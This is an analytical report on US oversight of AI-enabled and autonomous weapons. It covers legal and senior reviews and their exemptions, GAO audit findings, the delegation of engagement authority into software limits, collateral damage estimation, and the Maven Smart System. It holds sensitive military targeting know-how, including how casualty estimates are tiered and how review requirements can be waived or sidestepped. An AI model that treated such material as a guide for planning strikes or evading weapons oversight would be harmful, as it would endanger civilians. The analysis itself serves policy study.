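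The Department of Defense requires weapons to have an interface that trained operators readily understand, with status reports and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The department's directive doesn't list what the operator must see about the target, so a designer could arguably satisfy it with the first screen.

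An operator-supervised weapon needs more than a button for stopping an attack. Engineers have to decide how long before firing the operator gets a warning, whether a stop command still works once a missile has left the launcher, and what the weapon does if the radio link fails. If the warning comes two seconds before the shot and a person needs five to understand it, the operator won't have time to decide whether to stop it.

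### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Its lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can direct it at a military objective.

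The last of these questions takes little time to answer for a rifle. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the answer depends on error rates, which the lawyer has to get from the testers. Software that wrongly flags 0.2% of objects may pass easily for use in an empty desert but not on a busy road. A legal review based on desert trials can approve the weapon for deserts, and the lawyer should state that limit because a later reader may otherwise take the approval as general.

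A Department of Defense directive requires a legal review before the department acquires or modifies any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's glossary doesn't define "modification", which matters for software that engineers might retrain every month. Reviewing every version would overwhelm the lawyers, but a retrained model may confuse objects that the previous version told apart. As a reasonable compromise, lawyers could approve a range of tested performance and review a new version only if it falls outside that range.

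Even a thorough legal review covers the weapon and its intended use, not any particular attack. It establishes that the weapon has lawful uses, but the people who carry out an attack must still decide whether, for example, they may fire a missile at a launcher with a bus beside it.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt uses need approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman must approve it. A working group of officials and lawyers advises them.

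In the first review, officials check the design and the plans for testing. In the second, before fielding, they must confirm that operators were able to exercise appropriate judgment in demonstrations, that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Officials should therefore review a weapon approved for deserts again before it is used in a port, though they must decide for themselves what counts as "substantially".

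The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of use:

| Exempt use | Example |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a launcher an officer chose |
| An operator-supervised weapon that defends an occupied base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and engages only objects | A ship's automatic gun firing at incoming missiles |
| An operator-supervised weapon that defends a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel, and engages only objects | A gun on an uncrewed boat firing at attacking drones |
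| An autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link |

Most of these exemptions make sense because they cover defence, objects or non-lethal force. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends more on intention. Officials must decide whether they intend a drone like the Altius to have an autonomous mode, and that decision determines whether it goes to senior review. They must document the exemption before development and again before fielding, which at least leaves a record for an auditor.

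The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It is narrower than that description suggests, because the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. But hurried tests and favourable legal opinions are most likely in urgent cases, so the waiver removes the senior review when it would be most useful.

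Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly acknowledged that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) about specific weapons in the process. The update made the procedure easier to follow by adding a flowchart and the working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light. That isn't necessarily a bad thing, because if nobody knows how to pass a review, people may design weapons to avoid it.

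### What the auditors found

The directive doesn't cover targeting software that only advises. For that, the Pentagon has broader guidance on "responsible AI", including six tenets from a 2021 memo. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Congress's auditors at the US Government Accountability Office published on 14 October 2026, examined how well the guidance was working. It covered ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition, from a department that had reported 378.

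The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, asking each about one project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six had identified operational risks and four had not. Seven expected someone to continuously monitor the system's output after fielding, and three didn't know whether anyone would. Four said no requirements for their project matched the responsible-AI tenets. The GAO cautioned that ten cases can't show how common any of this is across the department.

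Careful teams find risks, so the six teams that found them are not obviously the worrying ones. The other four may have had simple projects or may not have looked hard. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that some of the ten were at an early stage, which could also explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring. That uncertainty is still the most troubling result for targeting, because without checks on the output after fielding, nobody will see the share of correct flags fall when the software moves from the desert to the port.

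The Responsible AI Division, the office meant to help with such problems, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April, and that the council coordinating the work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing gap, but had done neither by 22 October.

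An earlier GAO review of how federal agencies buy AI shows how they can lose what they learn about a product. Biometric Update reports that officials at the federal emergency agency told a supplier that its model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but didn't document the feedback, so other officials could later buy from the same supplier without hearing of the problem. In targeting, confusing one kind of building with another can be fatal. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon, among others, start collecting such lessons systematically.

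### How fast to approve a weapon against drones

The auditors wanted more capacity for checking, but on 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of weapons and sensors against drones. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a general target of completing legal reviews within ten days after the lawyers receive the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests support a finding of low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals.

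The memo also changes the incentives of the officials who approve requests. According to ExecutiveGov, they must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Anyone who refuses a request has to sign an explanation, which goes to the task force leading the department's counter-drone work. If an official hasn't answered within thirty days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also sends completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

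There is a good case for all this. Unidentified drones have been flying over American bases, and a tested jammer protects nobody while it sits in a warehouse waiting for two offices to repeat the same safety review. A reviewer who approves a bad system may face an inquiry, but one who delays a good system for six months usually doesn't, even if a drone kills someone in the meantime. Making people account for delay corrects that imbalance. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the task force's spokesman as refusing to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The ten days are also less drastic than they sound, because they begin only once the lawyers have the information they need, and the memo doesn't change the rules on operational use.

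Hegseth also made a broader claim in a January speech quoted by KJZZ, that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is harder to accept as a general rule, since he compares two risks without measuring either. Three Democratic senators warned the Pentagon in September that it might be putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times.

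Much of the danger from counter-drone weapons depends on where they are used. Jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). A November agreement between five departments therefore gives the Federal Aviation Administration a part in assessing proposed systems, and the agency can restrict airspace if it thinks the precautions are inadequate. A jammer that is harmless at a remote range may be dangerous beside an airport even if its configuration hasn't changed, so the ban on repeat reviews is safe only if officials count a new location as a material change.

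Many of these weapons are also exempt from senior review, either because an operator supervises them in defence of a base or because they only jam their targets. For these weapons, the legal and safety reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up are among the few remaining checks. Ten days is enough for a lawyer to read good test results, but if the tests covered only the desert, the lawyer needs the time and standing to ask for more. An interim approval is defensible if it states the test conditions and lapses when troops move the system somewhere with different conditions. The official who writes it will have a thirty-day deadline and must explain any refusal to the task force, but the department's announcement describes no duty to explain an approval.

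## Delegating authority, from orders to software settings

Reviewers decide whether troops may have a weapon, but not who may fire it or at what. Commanders delegate that authority down the chain of command, letting subordinates make certain decisions within limits and keeping the others for themselves. An officer who sends a drone to search a valley for missile launchers is also delegating, but has to express each limit as a software setting.

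### From the President to the operator

Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a given kind of target, and a named commander or delegate holds it. In an American-led operation, the decisions typically divide like this:

| Level | What it decides | What it keeps or refers upwards | What it may pass down |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and Secretary of Defense | The aims of the campaign and the limits on force | Approval of the most sensitive targets | Command of the operation and most targeting decisions |
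| Joint force commander | Priorities, acceptable risk and who holds engagement authority | Keeps the decision on which targets are time-sensitive; refers up strikes that exceed the region's limits | Validation of targets and approval of the priority list |
| Officer on shift in the operations centre | Whether to approve a particular attack | Refers up any attack outside the delegated limits | Timing and last checks |
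| Operator or aircrew | Whether the scene matches the order, and whether to fire or hold | Refers up a change of target | Tracking and steering and, with an autonomous weapon, the choice of target |
| Software | Whatever its settings allow | Refers up the cases its settings exclude | Commands to individual drones, if it controls a swarm |

Rules of engagement apply at all these levels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) index of directives dates the standing American rules to 13 June 2005, and commanders add further rules for each operation. These rules can be stricter than the law, but they can't permit what it forbids. For example, the rules for an operation can forbid attacks on a power station that supplies both an army and a city, even if it is a lawful target. Troops who come under attack keep their right of self-defence, so they don't need a general's approval before firing back.

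Authority can pass through several people before it reaches the officer on shift. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Targeting*, the air component commander, who directs the operation's aircraft, holds operational authority only because the joint force commander has delegated it. When the air component commander is asleep, someone else approves attacks.

Commanders pass down their intentions along with their authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the joint force commander to explain the aim and the acceptable risk clearly enough that an officer on the scene can act when there is no time to consult. An officer who knows that the aim is to protect a city from missiles can let a damaged launcher go if attacking it would endanger a bus. A drone with the order "attack launchers of this model" can take that aim into account only if someone has turned it into a setting.

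### How the target, the expected harm and the urgency change who decides

Suppose a drone finds three missile launchers, one in open desert, one beside a block of flats and one against an embassy wall. The officer on shift might be able to approve an attack on the first without asking anyone, but need the joint force commander's permission to attack the second and permission from Washington to attack the third.

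In the same index, the procedure for sending sensitive targets to the Secretary of Defense or the President is dated 12 November 2013 and marked secret, so the public knows that it exists but not all the thresholds that trigger it. The general practice, according to a passage from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual quoted by The Cipher Brief, is to present attacks with "higher risks of incidental harm" to more senior commanders.

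Those thresholds can change considerably during one war. Early in the campaign against Islamic State, only the head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, could approve a strike that might harm civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the coalition later let the commander of the task force fighting the group, or that commander's deputy, make the decision. By April 2016, i360Gov reported, a still lower-ranking officer could approve some of these strikes, depending on how many civilians were at risk. Where the fighting was heaviest, officers could approve an attack likely to kill or wound ten civilians if they judged the target important enough.

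The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, said delegation let the coalition respond faster. Pilots dropped a record number of bombs in November 2015, after lower-level commanders gained authority over riskier strikes. The timing fits Warren's explanation, but a heavier ground campaign could also have produced more targets.

A casualty cut-off is the number of expected civilian casualties, such as ten, above which an attack needs higher approval. The Pentagon dropped the numerical cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that these numbers are critical because they force commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. But a fixed number can also stop a valuable attack when the general who could approve it is out of reach. General Lloyd Austin, who led Central Command during part of the campaign, was known for giving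 field commanders some flexibility when a cut-off constrained them.

A cut-off for expected civilian deaths is a sensible way to decide who must approve an attack, but it's dangerous if officers treat it as the number of deaths they're allowed to cause. An attack expected to kill two civilians may be excessive if it would destroy only an empty supply lorry, while one expected to kill twelve may be proportionate if it stops a missile aimed at a crowded city. Under the 2018 targeting manual, attacks beyond a region's limits still go to a higher authority, but the manual doesn't require those limits to include a casualty number. Commands would do well to keep one, provided that officers still judge whether each attack below it is justified.

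Urgency tends to move decisions down the chain of command. If a launcher will stay within reach for ten minutes and headquarters needs fifteen to answer, leaving the decision to headquarters means letting the launcher go. In a major campaign, the Joint Chiefs accept that a commander may take a higher risk to civilians to attack weapons of mass destruction quickly. In a smaller operation, they expect the same risk to require slower and more detailed coordination.

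Referring a strike decision to a more senior commander doesn't always improve it. A general can better judge whether destroying one launcher matters to the campaign, but an operator watching live video can see a bus near the launcher. It is sensible to let the general set the acceptable risk and let the operator refuse to strike when the scene looks wrong.

### Lists that settle questions in advance

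The no-strike list records earlier decisions about places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction they have since replaced, requires each regional commander to approve the list for that region. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites, refugee camps and dams, and a less sensitive one includes homes, markets and food stores. The President and the Secretary of Defense can change the categories, while the regional command can remove individual entries.

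The restricted list covers lawful targets. Each entry gives the restriction, the reason for it and the person who can approve an attack, so an officer who finds a radar on the list knows whom to ask for approval.

Staff must check every dynamic target against the no-strike list, however little time they have. If the enemy stores weapons in a school, the regional commander or an authorised delegate may decide that the school has lost its protection. Staff must then record its military use in the target database and take it off the list before anyone attacks it. Before attacking a hospital, the force must normally also give a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply. Adding a place to the list is easier, since a command may list a clinic while it is still verifying the report. It is sensible to make removal harder, because attacking a hospital that was removed by mistake can kill patients,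 which is worse than losing a legitimate target that was listed by mistake.

The lists can still be incomplete or out of date. A clinic that opened last week has legal protection even if nobody has listed it, so its absence from the database isn't permission to attack. The Joint Chiefs warn that delays in sending out changes increase the risk of unnecessary harm. A drone that took off with this morning's copy can't use an entry added at noon unless someone can send it the update.

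NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016) also calls for particular care with targets near places on the no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation to the paragraph containing this guidance, arguing that the duty to minimise collateral damage comes from the principle of proportionality, not distinction. The disagreement was about the legal source of the duty, so it gave American officers no reason to take less care.

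### Turning an order into settings

For a drone that searches by itself, an officer can turn an order into six kinds of limit. Each preserves a different part of the officer's judgment:

| Limit | Example for a drone hunting launchers | Human judgment it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Class of target | One model of launcher, and never a person | Which objects are lawful and worth attacking |
| Area | A valley without villages | Which civilians and buildings an attack could endanger |
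| Time window | Thirty minutes after release | How long the facts behind the order will remain true |
| Number of engagements | Two | How much force the aim justifies before someone looks at the results |
| Required confidence | A score of at least 95 out of 100 | How much doubt to accept before firing |
| Conditions for stopping or asking | Stop if a bus approaches; ask if the vehicle might be a crane | Which situations need a fresh decision |

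The Department of Defense names time and area in its directive and refers to the rest only generally, as other relevant constraints. These limits depend on one another. A valley that is empty at dawn may fill with traders by nine, so a limit on area also needs a limit on time. Restricting the software to a narrow class of target offers little protection if it mistakes cranes for launchers.

Limiting the number of engagements reduces the damage from errors that the other limits miss. If 78% of the software's flags are right, as in the earlier desert example, a drone that attacks twenty flagged objects will hit about four wrong ones on average, while a drone that stops after two attacks will average fewer than one. The share of wrong attacks stays the same, but a person gets an early chance to notice the mistakes and call off the search.

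Setting the required confidence is harder. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that in abstract discussions, people tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a particular threshold. Software puts this simplification into practice by applying the same score everywhere within its limits. An officer might accept more doubt about a launcher preparing to fire at a city than about one parked with its engine off. A single setting can't reflect that difference, though designers could set a stricter score for the parked launcher or make the drone request a human decision.

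A drone can get permission to attack only if its radio link works and a person has time to answer. Designers therefore have to decide what it does when nobody replies. If it breaks off, an attack still needs a person's consent, but if it goes ahead, the enemy can remove that requirement by jamming the link. If the drone requests permission for every lorry, an operator facing forty requests an hour will probably start answering without looking.

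The officer has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage beforehand, for every attack the settings allow, because no setting in the table does this for the attack that eventually happens. If the settings permit a strike on a low-value launcher beside an occupied farmhouse, the officer should be willing to defend that strike as well as the more likely strike on a launcher on an empty track. If the officer wouldn't approve the strike near the farmhouse, the area needs to be smaller or the stopping conditions stricter.

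Who can change a setting matters as much as what it is set to. A practical rule would let anyone lower in the chain of command tighten a limit, but let only the person who set it, or a superior, loosen it. An operator could then shrink the search area when refugees appear, but couldn't extend it to the next valley after finding the first one empty.

The supplier shouldn't have that power by accident. NSPM-11 already bars companies from disabling deployed models, as Constantin reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026), but routine updates pose a less obvious problem. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that even a beneficial update can change a model's pattern of errors, so a score of 95 may no longer mean what it did in the tests. They want the state to control the confidence limits, the rules for referring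 decisions upwards and the choice of version, including whether to return to an earlier one. Their design is a proposal, and no trial shows how it performs under pressure, but the case for keeping the same version throughout a mission doesn't depend on such a trial.

### When a tank formation scatters

Just Security describes a case in which a formation of tanks scatters after someone has selected it and before the drones arrive. Suppose an operator selects such a formation as a specific target group, and the drones reach the area twenty minutes later. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²).

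The area grows with the square of the delay, from about 20 square kilometres after five minutes to about 79 after ten. Rivers, woods and the tanks' last known direction would narrow the search, but the drones may still have a large area to search. If one of them finds a lone tank eight kilometres from the original position, does the operator's selection still cover it?

A commander could reasonably conclude that the operator's selection still covers a tank that has left the formation. The operator chose a particular set of vehicles, and the directive doesn't require them to stay in formation. Tanks scatter because they expect an attack, so if the selection lapsed whenever they scattered, they could easily avoid being targeted. Semi-autonomous missiles can already follow a target that moves after launch. If intelligence shows no other tanks within fifty kilometres, this one almost certainly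 came from the formation.

The argument for the opposite answer is that if the drone can identify a tank only by its model, it can't tell a selected tank from any other of that model, and a model of tank is too broad to count as a specific target group. Suppose the formation had ten tanks and another ten enemy tanks were already in the circle. If the drone is equally likely to meet any of the twenty, the lone tank has an even chance of being one the operator chose, even if the drone never mistakes another vehicle for a tank. Keeping unselected tanks out of a seeker's view is hard across 314 square kilometres.

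The surroundings have changed as well. The operator may have selected tanks in an open field, but this one may have stopped beside a clinic. According to Just Security, searching for scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection, even if the drones stayed within their assigned area.

The original selection of the tank should lapse if tracking fails, and an operator should then select it again. If a surveillance drone followed the tank from the formation to the clinic, the operator's choice still identifies it, though someone must reassess the danger to patients. If the sensors lost it, staff would probably have to return to the fix step, as with the launcher that drove behind a hill. A drone that can recognize only the tank's model should not skip that step either.

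Those ten other tanks are presumably lawful targets too, so hitting one wouldn't by itself be an attack on a civilian object. The mistake would still matter for the rules on autonomy, because nobody had selected that tank. It would be more serious for the people in the clinic if the drone couldn't detect them. Limiting the swarm to ten engagements would stop it from destroying more tanks than the operator selected, but it wouldn't ensure that the swarm hit the selected tanks or that people nearby were safe.

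Asking again may be impossible if the enemy is jamming the radio. The drones can break off the attack, or the force can prepare for jamming by having them approved beforehand as autonomous weapons and setting limits for a wider search. The second option could be lawful in a desert with no civilians. Interpreting "group" to mean any tank in the circle would bypass the senior review intended for autonomous weapons.

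### Who answers for a delegated attack

Suppose the drone attacks the tank beside the clinic and kills patients. The commander who approved the mission never saw the clinic but is still responsible for the attack. Commanders who delegate a task remain responsible for the decision to delegate it, including the choice of subordinate or system, the limits and the arrangements for calling off the attack. If responsibility moved with the task, commanders could escape blame by delegating whatever was most likely to go wrong.

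Under the directive, everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons, including subordinates, must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Software can't be held accountable in court or taught a soldier's duty through punishment, so commanders and operators keep their duties when they give it a task. According to Bloomberg, the April 2026 targeting manual makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area.

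NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in October 2021 and revised in July 2024, state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, presents them alongside the British standard of "appropriate human oversight", issued in November 2024. Both phrases mean that a person must remain involved, but neither by itself specifies how much a commander should understand about the software before using it.

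Critics object that a commander may be unable to foresee what the software will do. The armed forces can still remove a commander whose unit performs badly, even if the commander committed no crime, but criminal guilt generally requires more than poor performance. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of subordinates' war crimes if the superior knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't form the intent that a war crime normally requires, so there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Prosecutors would then have to prove the commander's own intent or, where the law allows it, recklessness. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply.

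The usual reply is that commanders need to foresee only the kind of mistake a system might make. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land but knows how widely shells scatter, and can keep them away from a hospital. A commander who knows a drone's error rate can likewise limit where it operates and how many attacks it makes. The directive supports this by requiring the services to ensure that commanders understand a system's limitations, including when an enemy tries to exploit them.

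The comparison with artillery holds only if tests have measured the errors in similar conditions. If a commander knows that testers never tested the drone on cranes and sends it to a port anyway, investigators can judge that choice. If the testers concealed this gap in testing, or a software update created it without the commander's knowledge, blaming only the commander would not address what caused it.

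Investigators therefore need to reconstruct what each person knew and decided. Wei and Shu propose logging the model version, the rules it triggered, any human intervention and the result. For the clinic, a useful record would also include the limits the commander set, the last confirmed sighting of the tank and any question the drone sent to its operator. Without those details, investigators might be unable to tell a reckless order from an operator's mistake or a software fault.

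## Building and approving a target list with software

In deliberate targeting, staff know each target beforehand, whereas a commander who sends a drone to search a valley has to set limits for targets nobody has seen yet. Staff may have kept a folder on a target for years, and several people examine it before an attack, so each of them has a chance to catch a mistake. Software now does part of the work at almost every step and has made it much faster.

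### From nomination to the last check

The detailed American rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) fits them into the wider targeting cycle. For a planned strike, such as the one on the missile launcher in its shelter, the steps run as follows:

| Step | Who decides | Main evidence | Compulsory? | What software does |
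|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | A command, service or agency proposes the target | A report or image that suggests military use | Yes | Flags objects in imagery and compares databases |
| Target development | Analysts, then an independent reviewer | The target folder | Yes | Brings many sources together on one map |
| Vetting | Intelligence agencies vote, but can't bind the commander | The folder and the intelligence behind it | No | Stores the votes |
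| Validation | The joint force commander or a senior delegate | The folder, the commander's aims and legal advice | Yes | Stores the decision and any restrictions |
| Choice of weapon | Weaponeers advise a commander | The target's size, hardness and defences | Yes | Models weapon effects and ranks available aircraft and weapons |
| Collateral damage estimate | An analyst estimates and a commander judges | Nearby buildings and likely numbers of people | Yes, except for some guns and rockets | Plots the danger area against the no-strike list |
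| Legal advice | A lawyer recommends and a commander decides | The folder, the estimate and the rules of engagement | Yes, at validation | Stores recommended restrictions |
| Approval | The joint force commander or a delegate | The ranked list of targets | Yes | Passes requests up the chain and orders down it |
| Last check | The unit that carries out the attack | The latest no-strike list and recent intelligence | Yes | Displays updated lists and live video |

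Almost anyone in the system can nominate a target, so the first real check is by a reviewer who didn't prepare the target's folder and who sends it back if something is missing. The folder on the launcher's shelter has to explain what the shelter does, why it matters to the enemy, what an attack should achieve and which reports support these claims. If a civilian site is close enough to be at risk, the folder must also give the site's distance and direction from the shelter.

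Four agencies normally vet a target: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). They have ten working days to vote, or 48 hours if the command explains why it can't wait. The Joint Chiefs of Staff provide a sample target folder on a fictional shipping company. In it, the imagery agency supports the nomination but asks the analysts to relabel an "unidentified area" on a picture almost four years old. The agency has recognised the area as a recreation area, so it belongs among the civilian concerns. Vetting is useful because people with other sources may know what the first analysts didn't.

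In 2016 the Joint Chiefs allowed commanders to skip vetting but recommended that they not do so. In 2018 they reserved vetting for doubtful targets. But a commander can send a doubtful target for vetting only if someone has noticed a reason for doubt, and an analyst who is wrong but confident won't report one.

A senior officer, usually the director of operations, first validates a target for planning. Closer to the operation, the target needs a second validation, for engagement, before it goes on the commander's ranked list. A second check makes sense because the rules of engagement and the number of civilians nearby can change after staff write the plan. A lawyer advises on whether the target is lawful and which restrictions to attach, but the officer decides.

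Each command also sets a date after which its intelligence on a target is too old. The target then comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. Before that date, the agencies should vet it again only if somebody observes a significant change in what it does. Staff recheck the pictures in the folder every five years during ordinary planning, and as quickly as possible before operations in a crisis. A barracks can become a school in less than five years, and if nobody corrects the database, the building stays a target. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) suggests this happened before the American strike in Minab, Iran.

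### Choosing a weapon and forecasting the harm

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that AI tools can do the weaponeers' work reliably without experienced people. They think software is much better suited to deciding which aircraft should carry which weapon to which target, and in what order. Delivery companies solve a similar problem with parcels, but a strike schedule can be efficient and still include unlawful targets.

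The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) gives staff five questions to answer when they estimate collateral damage. Have they positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them? If not, how many civilians would the attack kill or injure? Is that harm excessive, or does a higher commander need to decide?

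Analysts work through up to five levels to answer the middle questions. At each of the first four, they draw a danger area around the target and stop if no civilian object lies inside it. Otherwise they move to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon, its fuse or its direction of approach produce a smaller area. Van Hoofstat (2017) illustrates the levels with radii of 500, 200, 100 and 20 metres. If a school stands 150 metres from the shelter, it is inside the first two circles but outside the third. The analysts can stop at the third level and report a "low" estimate, provided the force uses the weapon and method that level assumes.

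A strike with a low estimate can still hurt people. At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance that fragments will seriously wound someone standing unprotected on open ground. A burst deep in the soil reduces the fragments but throws up debris, and a burst in the air spares buildings but is more dangerous for anyone outside. Each method protects some people better than others, so the analyst needs to know where people are likely to be.

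If a civilian object is still inside the smallest circle, analysts go to the fifth level and estimate casualties. Van Hoofstat gives the example of a headquarters in Tripoli, where the estimate is 250 casualties, apparently for daytime, and 12 at night. The target may therefore be attacked only at night.

Software can quickly compare the danger area with the no-strike list, as long as the coordinates are accurate. Analysts can also make this comparison by hand. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), they qualify in a five-day course, which now teaches the July 2024 edition of the instruction.

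The 2015 method leaves out some causes of civilian deaths. It doesn't count passing cars or pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, it assumes that the weapon works, and it excludes secondary explosions. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives stored there devastated the surrounding district and killed dozens of civilians.

The Pentagon says its process is rigorous and that it updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, Defense Daily reports. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in a footnote to their 2015 instruction that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, which better forecasting can do little to prevent. If a target folder describes a school as a barracks, an analyst may carefully estimate the harm to people in the surrounding houses without counting the children in the school.

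### Approval and the last look

Planning for air attacks normally takes 72 hours, from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the ranked target list closes 36 hours before that 24-hour day begins. An attack near the end of the day is therefore based on a list that closed almost 60 hours earlier.

Staff have kept much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters may hold different versions. If staff move a clinic to the no-strike list but one headquarters still has the old version, its planners may send an aircraft to bomb the clinic. A single shared record would prevent that mistake. It would also let planners add an urgent target without rebuilding the whole schedule by hand, so they would have less reason to close the list so early.

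During the last check before an attack, someone watching live video may notice something that isn't on the target list, such as children in a courtyard. A cruise missile has no crew to make this check, so unless somebody is watching the target through another sensor, the last person to decide may have only the information in the target folder.

### The Maven Smart System in use

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform that grew out of the project drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024 and has added more since. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth figures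 that the total has since reached about 80,000.

Suppose a satellite photographs the launcher's compound. A recognition model finds a large vehicle and draws a yellow box around it on the analyst's map. The analyst checks it against other sources, confirms or corrects the label, and passes the vehicle into the target workflow as a possible target. The software then ranks the aircraft, guns and missiles that could attack it. An officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and send a request up the chain of command. Once a person approves the attack, the software can send the order to an artillery unit without anyone retyping the coordinates. The officer watches the result on the same screen.

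Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. With the information in one place, an analyst can check a vehicle against radar and intercepted signals without walking to another terminal, and staff don't risk mistyping a grid reference as they copy it across. But a combined display can also make a decision look better supported than it is. If three entries on the map all come from one old report, the analyst needs to be able to see that they aren't independent confirmations.

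The recognition models performed poorly in their early years. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how soldiers in the same corps noticed that the models performed worse when the weather changed and worked with developers to improve them. CSIS reports dramatic improvement since the Bloomberg figures but gives no newer recognition scores.

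The best-known claim about Maven, that about 20 people did the work of 2,000, comes from Probasco's study. In the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, while CSIS attributes it to the 2023 and 2024 exercises.

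A hundredfold reduction in staff is remarkable, even as a rough comparison. But the corps was attacking practice targets, so the exercises couldn't show how often a team of 20 would mistake a school for a barracks in a real city. The published comparison measures efficiency and gives no error rate for either team. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgment. The figures it cites establish the speed but not the rest of the claim, which may still be true.

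### What language models add

A recognition model finds a truck in a picture. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, an officer can ask in ordinary English which trucks have visited a compound this month and what they might be doing there. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said language models can find patterns in thousands of detections over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Palantir's other language tools search documents that users upload and let staff build assistants or new functions without writing code.

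An unnamed intelligence official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision.

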